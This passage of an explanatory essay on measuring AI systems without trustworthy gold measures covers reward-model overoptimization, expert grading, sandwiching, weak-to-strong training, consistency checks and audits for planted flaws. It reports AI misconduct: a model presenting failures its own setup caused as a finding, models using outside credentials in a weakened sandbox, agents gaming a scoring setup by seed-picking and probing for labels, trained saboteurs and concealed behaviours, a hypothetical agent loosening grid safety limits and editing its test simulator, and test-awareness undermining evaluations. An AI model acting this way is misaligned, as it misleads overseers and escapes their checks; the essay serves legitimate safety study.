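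The drawback of following the rule is that the data held in reserve could have improved the product. Zhao and colleagues gave agents more tests of combined features while keeping the final hidden tests the same. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so a developer who kept all such tests in reserve would have ended up with a worse database. On the compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points.

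Repeated use also makes a held-out measure less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 400 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. Each result has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 results will be about 4.3 points too high on average, so the winner's measured accuracy will be about 74%. This is best-of-n again, with versions of a model in place of responses. Stopping a training run where the gold score peaks has the same effect on a smaller scale.

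A bigger test reduces this kind of luck. With 10,000 questions, the overstatement falls to about 0.9 points. More questions don't help if one version scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test, because adding questions doesn't remove the flaw. A developer can deal with both problems by using one measure to choose a model and a different one, ideally only once, to estimate how good it is. New questions can replace old ones, but someone has to write them and keep them private. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

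### Refreshing the proxy

A developer can also use new gold judgements to retrain the proxy. In the formula from Gao and colleagues, spreading the same distance over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score in a single round peaks at 1.8, at a distance of about 4.5. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 2.5, which more than doubles the score. The second round contributes 1.2 of this, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.5.

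The estimate assumes that the coefficients are constant and that distances add up from round to round. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, two rounds of 4 nats each have a distance of 2 per round and 4 in total, which corresponds to 16 nats. Gao and colleagues based the additivity assumption on how the divergence grew in their runs.

The later experiment by Wolf and colleagues supports the general idea. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at such distances for every way of combining the preference data, as long as the policy restarted from its original version each round. The diminishing gains they found also fit a logarithm.

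But this isn't a real test of the formula, because each round was a full training run of 6,000 steps, whereas the formula divides one run into shorter pieces. Restarting the policy also means that the distances from each round can't be summed. The runs that continued from the previous policy were closer to the formula's assumption, but their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is probably because each round went far past the peak before the next began.

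Refreshing the proxy also gradually turns the gold measure into the target. Each round adds more of the gold model's judgements to the training data, so the proxy learns to reproduce them, including the wrong ones. Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and score the results, so the shrinking gap between proxy and gold scores can't reveal the gold model's errors. A company that refreshes its reward model with human judgements would need to keep some out of training in each round, preferably from people with more time or better information than those who label the training data.

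## Which properties of advanced AI have no trustworthy gold measure?

Reserving human judgements to check a proxy only helps if people can make those judgements reliably. Reliable judgements are easy to get for some properties of an AI system and take a lot of time and effort for others. For a few properties, nobody yet knows how to get them. The table sorts properties by what a gold measure would require.

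| Property | What a gold measure would require |
|---|---|
| Correctness of a formal proof | A computer, and agreement on what the proof should prove |
| Quality of professional work | Hours of an expert's time |
| Effects that come late or happen once | Waiting, or many similar cases |
| Quality of work that evaluators can't follow | A judge who understands the work better than they do |
| Behavior when nobody is testing | Observations that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use |
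| Service to what people value | A way to tell preferences from mistakes, and to handle disagreement |

### Proofs that a computer can check

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), came with two versions of the proof, one in the proof-checking language Lean.

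Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. It rejects wrong arguments however persuasive they are, so it holds up far better under optimization than a reward model does. Even if a system makes a million attempts and keeps whichever one Lean accepts, the extra attempts don't make that proof less reliable unless one of them exposes a bug in Lean.

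But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Someone has to translate the conjecture into Lean, and Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A translator who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but is much easier to prove. The formal statement serves as a label for the conjecture, and that label can be wrong even when the proof is correct.

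Even so, the check saves a lot of work, because a specialist has to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Many analysts know the local smoothing conjecture well, so one of them would probably notice a mistranslation soon. The risk is greater for software, where a full description of what a program should do can be almost as long as the program.

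### Work that experts can grade

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each score is the share of rubric items that the output met, and the rubric lists what Epoch would expect of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

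*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable scored 82% and Astra 65% when graded by hand.

A tie on an index can hide differences between kinds of work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, which are earlier versions of the same models. Astra set a record in math, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Epoch reviewed eight and judged one sound and three flawed, while the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

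Expert graders can catch mistakes that an automatic check would easily miss. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader has to know how such experiments work to see that the setup caused the failures.

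Hand grading has weaknesses too. The October round had only 11 tasks, so if they all count equally, one task can move a model's average by up to 9 points. A model can also earn the easy rubric items and miss the hard ones, and Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% score doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. The result also depends on the standard. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it expects of an employee. AI graders would be cheaper, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

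Good experimental design can sometimes make an expert grader unnecessary. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of how much AI helps researchers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the gold measure is time, the study produces a useful result without anyone having to judge the quality of research, though it can't show whether the script was worth speeding up.

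Much of what employers and regulators want to know about AI does have a trustworthy gold measure. For example, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. It didn't need a theory of good charts to make that decision. Properties without a gold measure are a minority of those that matter in daily use, but they include some of the most important ones for safety.

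### Outcomes that come late or only once

Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI. The AI failed every task, and Ho predicted that it would no longer fail them all by the end of the decade. No expert can grade that prediction in 2026, however much time and money Epoch spends on it. The same is true of an AI system's advice on where to store nuclear waste. A forecaster's good record on questions that resolve within months is only modest evidence of skill at predicting what will happen in decades.

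A single outcome is weak evidence about which of two forecasts was better. Suppose one system puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and no disaster occurs. The first system gave that result a probability of 99%, and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favors the first system by a factor of only 1.1.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. After n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free trials under realistic conditions. A developer can run that many for a tool that completes lines of code, but there may be only one trial for a system that has to steer a national power grid through a crisis.

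### Research that its judges can't follow

Many AI companies hope to use AI systems for alignment research, the study of how to make such systems do what people intend. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate the results. Some research tries to improve a number, such as a benchmark score, and some is experimental science that others can repeat. Carlsmith thinks the hardest kind to evaluate is conceptual research, such as an argument that a certain training method will still produce trustworthy systems when they are much more capable than people.

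People can often check work that they couldn't have produced, as the Lean proof shows, so fewer properties lack a trustworthy gold measure than it first appears. But in the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators who had three minutes to judge long passages approved more wrong answers after the model's training than before. More time would probably have helped them, but it may help less with conceptual alignment research, where specialists disagree about which arguments are sound. The decisive test of such an argument is whether the more capable system turns out to be trustworthy, and that result might come only once, and too late to be useful.

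Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it. Patients follow a doctor's advice without checking the reasoning because they have grounds to trust the doctor. People could rely on an AI researcher in the same way if they could measure its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave across situations, including when nobody is checking.

### Systems that notice a test

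An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

An honest model and a deceptive one could both produce this figure of 96%, so it isn't evidence of bad intent. The model was in a test, and a system that reasons carefully about its situation should notice when a scenario looks artificial. It can also consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it.

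Good test results are much less informative when a model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases but mentions in 960 of them that it might be in a test. If all 1,000 cases were a fair sample of ordinary use, we could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But it didn't mention a test in only 40 cases, and 40 clean cases are consistent with a misbehavior rate as high as 7%. The model could also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

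If a model suspects it is being tested just as often when it is helping customers, tests are still a fair sample of its behavior. They fail as a measure when its thoughts about being tested differ between tests and real work and affect what it does. The error could make the model look safer or less safe than it is. For example, a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real.

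An improvement in Anthropic's own tests is hard to interpret. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the model, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, did so in 39%, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which could explain part of the drop. But Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, so suspicion is probably not the whole explanation.

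Developers can also watch what systems do in real use, often by having a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible and found many of them weakening in new models, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

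Even perfect knowledge of how people behave would not reveal what they want. A woman might talk about saving money but spend her whole salary every month. Her bank statements would look the same whether she wants to save but lacks willpower, or prefers spending and doesn't mean what she says.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observed behavior, or policy, is then

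π = p(R)

An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two, so behavior alone rules out no preferences. Three absurd explanations fit everything that a person does:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces π | 0 for every action | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
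| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always makes the worst possible choice |

Collecting more data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict every action.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running any correct planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy. The three absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases has to be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes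 little extra code, so we can't even tell from simplicity whether the person likes or hates a given outcome.

An AI system that guessed the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards. It implies that, whatever the system does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

One reply is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and agree that their theorem is false in some languages, such as one in which the correct explanation is a single character. They argue that it holds in any reasonable language, but researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable". Another reply is that many apparent biases are sensible ways to use limited time and brainpower, so people may be more rational than they look. Armstrong and Mindermann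 consider this extremely hard to apply in practice, and they object that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

In practice, people work out each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. For example, most of us treat sincere regret as a sign that someone chose badly. An AI system could use the same assumptions, so the result doesn't make preferences unmeasurable. But asking people what they want also requires assumptions, because speech is behavior too, and someone has to decide when to believe it.

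Developers already make an assumption of this kind when they train reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula allows only for random mistakes by raters, so it treats any consistent mistake, such as choosing confident wrong answers, as a preference.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Even clear-thinking raters may disagree about a response, and a single rater may find two ratings equally defensible. For example, a joke about a politician might be offensive on one reading of the guidelines and acceptable on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which examines how developers check AI judges against human ratings.

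Usually each person has to choose a single rating, and the developer combines these choices into one gold label. This can reward the wrong judge. Suppose "acceptable" and "offensive" are both reasonable ratings for 30 of 100 responses, and most people choose "acceptable" for each of them. Judge A also chooses "acceptable" for all 30 but gets 7 of the 70 clear cases wrong. Judge B chooses "offensive" for the 30 and gets every clear case right, so all of its ratings are reasonable. Yet judge A agrees with 93% of the gold labels and judge B with only 70%.

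Guerdan and colleagues instead ask people to mark every rating they consider reasonable. Judge B would then score 100%, and judge A would still score 93%. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual method sometimes chose a judge that performed about 30% worse than the one theirs chose.

This is an improvement when the instructions are vague or a case is borderline. It can't settle a dispute in which one group considers only "offensive" reasonable and another considers only "acceptable" reasonable. Researchers can record both views accurately, but to turn them into a single gold label they have to decide whose view counts, and they can't settle that by collecting more ratings.

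### What an unmeasured error could cost

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an error nobody can measure would usually be harmful if the system is sufficiently capable. They study objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brings them about.

One of their examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the limits, and it can keep passing the tests by editing the simulator. Both numbers then improve while a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. An incompetent agent would be safer, because it couldn't get its software changes accepted.

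Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal. The first will probably fall over, leaving the world about as good as it was. The second might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

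They then ask how much information about people's true preferences a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A share s of outcomes is safe, and each outcome has a probability a of being attainable. If the designer wants a safe result with probability V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))] bits

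To see why, suppose that a is one in a million. We can sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know in advance which group will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. The expression in square brackets is what this requires for each group, and 1/a is the number of groups.

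If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer will settle for a 50% chance of safety, the designer needs about 4 bits of information per group, or 4 million bits altogether. Each comparison supplies at most 1 bit when the designer chooses the pairs without hidden knowledge of the true preferences, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. The largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000.

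Four million comparisons would be expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest, however, that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem requires only enough information to find some safe outcome, which could be far less than a full description of one if safe outcomes are common. The size of the danger therefore depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

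The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but real reward models do generalize, although imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes form clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same value. They argue that the problem remains just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

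The argument depends heavily on that step. If a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the multiplier 1/a depends on how those chances are related. If the outcomes are all attainable together or not at all, the multiplier is still a million. If their chances are independent, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, and the multiplier falls to 1.6. A broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" probably falls between these extremes. A small multiplier would remove most of the reason for thinking a safe proxy is impossible to build, but it wouldn't prove that building one is easy, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

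Aouad and colleagues analyzed a similar selection problem and reached a much milder conclusion. They assume that responses missing from the comparison data are on average as good as the original policy's, so choosing one blindly does not lower quality on average. Marklund and colleagues assume that choosing an outcome by an irrelevant goal gives a result far worse than the status quo, and their catastrophic result depends on this assumption as well as on the lack of information. The milder assumption suits experiments in which an ordinary language model writes all the responses. It is harder to defend for a system that could redesign a power grid, because many of its options would be unlike anything people have tried.

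Marklund and colleagues also assume that the designer commits to a proxy before learning which outcomes are attainable, and that the agent finds the best possible plan for that proxy. But developers can retrain a system after seeing what it does, and training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues the reward relentlessly. Marklund and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that their results apply to any objective produced by current industrial methods. Retraining does depend on somebody noticing the error in time to correct it. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually fix a particular failure after identifying it, but failures are hardest to identify for the properties that lack a gold measure.

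Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization together improve on the status quo, however little information the designer can provide. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but gives no way to find it without knowing the true reward.

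## What can be used when there is no gold measure?

Researchers can prepare for problems without known answers by testing a method of supervising AI on problems with known answers, which they hide from the people using the method. Comparing the results with the answers at the end shows how well the method works without a gold measure, at least on problems of that kind.

### Keeping the experts out until the end

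In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. It uses a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without help from experts, who only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a medical book. If they fail, the researchers revise the method for getting reliable work from the model and repeat the experiment. The researchers hope to find a method that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert can grade the result.

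In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts. One group answered exam questions on specialized subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Both groups could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant.

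| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people using the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. Some asked about each answer choice in a fresh conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the reading task, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

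They were much worse at recognizing when they were wrong. The combined votes had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong, which accounts for about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes. On the reading task, about 11 of the 14 mistakes had the highest possible confidence. Without an answer key, someone who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the errors.

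How the votes were combined probably contributed to this. Individual participants were 80% confident on average in the exam task and 75% in the reading task, which is close to how often they were right. But Bowman and colleagues multiplied the participants' probabilities together, as if their judgements were independent. This rule makes four people who are each 60% sure of the same answer more than 99% sure as a group. The participants had all consulted the same assistant, so one plausible falsehood could mislead the whole group.

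The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed one of the main difficulties, deciding when a method is reliable enough to use. They also excluded one participant from each group who did far better than the others without help. Sandwiching requires people who lack the skill in question, but excluding the strongest participants makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

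### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong training uses a small AI model in place of the non-experts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

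PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the large model did only as well as its teacher, and a negative PGR means that it did worse. A PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report accuracies from 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average the weak models scored 79.2%, the strong models trained on their labels 82.5%, and the ceiling models 86.3%. Those averages give

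PGR = (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2) = 0.46

The figure depends on what counts as the ceiling. Goel and colleagues argue that the true ceiling is higher, because the weak model contains some knowledge that the strong one lacks. With their estimate of 89.2%, the same students would have recovered only 0.33 of the gap.

A student can outperform the teacher whose labels it copies. Burns and colleagues explain that a large model has already learned the relevant concepts from its general training, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. The teacher's mistakes also seem hard to imitate, and larger students agreed with them less often than smaller ones did.

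On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, however, only about 10% of the gap was recovered. This is discouraging, because learning what people prefer is closer to the problem developers need to solve.

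When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose during training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors, much like the gold score in an overoptimization study. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on the preference data and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

Later experiments show that the result depends on the setting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted image, and the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of them. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. If that pattern holds generally, the method works least well when the student is far more capable than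 its supervisor, which is when people would need it most.

AI agents have achieved the highest score so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning existing methods on chat preferences, which yielded a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also did well on two new kinds of task, with a PGR of 0.94 in math and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in math but made coding performance worse.

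The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others recovered correct labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. The researchers also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method improved performance by half a point, which could easily be chance. The researchers suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the model, and they tested only one simple way of getting it.

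### Looking for flaws that somebody planted

A related kind of experiment tests whether auditors can find a defect that researchers have trained into a model. Because the researchers know what the defect is, they can tell whether an auditor who wasn't told about it has found it. Marks and colleagues used this design in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations across the models. The auditor had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

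The automated system's reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The system had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. Twenty damning conversations out of 2,100 are less than 1%, so they hardly change an average. The auditor found these conversations by reading the ones with the most suspicious scores.

The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit can catch open sabotage. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 56 models that conceal their flaws. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country. The researchers planted every behavior in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then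 used two methods to train the models not to confess. For models trained on documents, the stronger method reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI system to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

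That average combines two very different success rates. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. Since half of the models were trained on documents and half on demonstrations, its success rate on those trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. Presumably a model that has read descriptions of its own behavior is more likely to reproduce them when it continues a text.

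Nobody knows which of these rates would apply to a flaw that arises by accident. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 85% of flaws, a clean audit reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If the auditor finds 31%, a clean audit reduces it only to about 7%. The assumption of no false alarms is generous to the AuditBench agent, which could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed. The sabotage experiment included two harmless models, which provided a small check for false alarms.

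### From cases with answers to cases without

All of these experiments rely on the assumption that a method that works where researchers know the answer will also work where they don't, but the two kinds of case may differ in ways that affect whether it works. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences. They studied methods for getting a language model to sort true statements from false ones using either no labels or labels from much easier tasks.

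Most test datasets make truth the most prominent difference between the statements. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, which asked whether public statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

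Test datasets also tend to contain equal numbers of good and bad examples, while real problems may be rare. The researchers tried to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe example above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Training on labels from easy tasks scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. No other method scored above 0.75 with either model.

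Finally, most tests include only questions that have an answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed math problems with political opinions, the methods labeled the opinions true or false about as confidently as they labeled the math. The researchers concede that this mixture is unrealistic, but warn that in real use, with no correct labels to compare against, such failures could go unnoticed until they do serious damage.

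Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results could be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than today's large models copy a small model's. Second, today's models have been trained on a great deal of text by people who can do the test tasks. This may make the right answers easier to draw out than they would be for tasks beyond human ability, for which no such text exists.

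Experiments with hidden answers are therefore better for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a method fails when the answers exist, there is little reason to trust it when they don't. Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient, and it is stronger evidence when the test cases are more like the real ones.

### What an inconsistency proves

Some checks can be done without ever learning the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for sets of answers that can't all be right. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would improve and then worsen, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

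Inconsistencies also show the minimum size of an error. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The correct probabilities add up to 100%, but these add up to 120%, so the two errors must total at least 20 percentage points. At least one of the forecasts is wrong by 10 points or more, although we can't tell which.

Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening would pass this check even if the event almost never happened. In an experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labeled examples for a gender-prediction task, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct.

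Developers can also use consistency to train a model. The method in that paper looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It works only if the model already treats the wanted concept as important. When the researchers defined the better poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems involved the sun.

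One of the agents' weak-to-strong methods rewarded the student for judging two responses the same way when their order was swapped. It recovered 0.93 of the gap, so the signal was useful in that setting. But consistency, like any measure, becomes less useful as a check once it is a target.

### Combining several imperfect measures

Medical researchers often have several tests for a disease and no reliable way to tell who has it. Latent-class analysis treats the patient's true condition as hidden and estimates each test's error rates from how often the tests agree.

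The statisticians Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without a gold measure, using two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are the disease rate in each population and, for each test, how often it detects the disease and how often it correctly clears a healthy person. Each population provides the shares of people who test positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second, and on neither. Those shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and the two together supply six, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

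The solution assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, which makes it risky for a fairness audit that uses two racial groups as the populations. If doctors miss more illness in one group, their diagnoses are not equally accurate in both, and the calculation assumes away the bias that the auditor is looking for.

It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the truth. In other words, among people who have the disease, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely. A simpler example with three AI judges shows why this matters. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, and each judge is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. If their errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree with probability

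a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which we can rearrange as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Writing the same equation for the other two pairs and combining all three gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Everything on the right is visible without knowing a single correct answer. If each pair of judges agrees on 68% of the questions, the right-hand side is 0.36, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.6 and each judge is 80% accurate. (They could also all be 20% accurate, so we have to assume that they do better than chance.)

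Now suppose that the judges are still 80% accurate, but all three make the same mistake on 15% of the questions, and each is wrong alone on a separate 5%. Each pair then agrees on 90% of the questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 95% because it in effect counts the shared mistakes as correct answers. The three equations still have an exact solution, so the problem can't be detected from the data. Reward-model ensembles have the same limitation.

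Evidence on AI models suggests that shared mistakes are common. Goel and colleagues built on an existing measure of how much two models' errors coincide:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would produce. In the example with shared mistakes, observed agreement is 0.90 and expected agreement is 0.68, so the similarity is 0.69. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for the models' probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers.

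They applied it to 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty didn't seem to explain this. The data predate the current generation of models and don't show what causes the trend. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that judges from different companies err independently.

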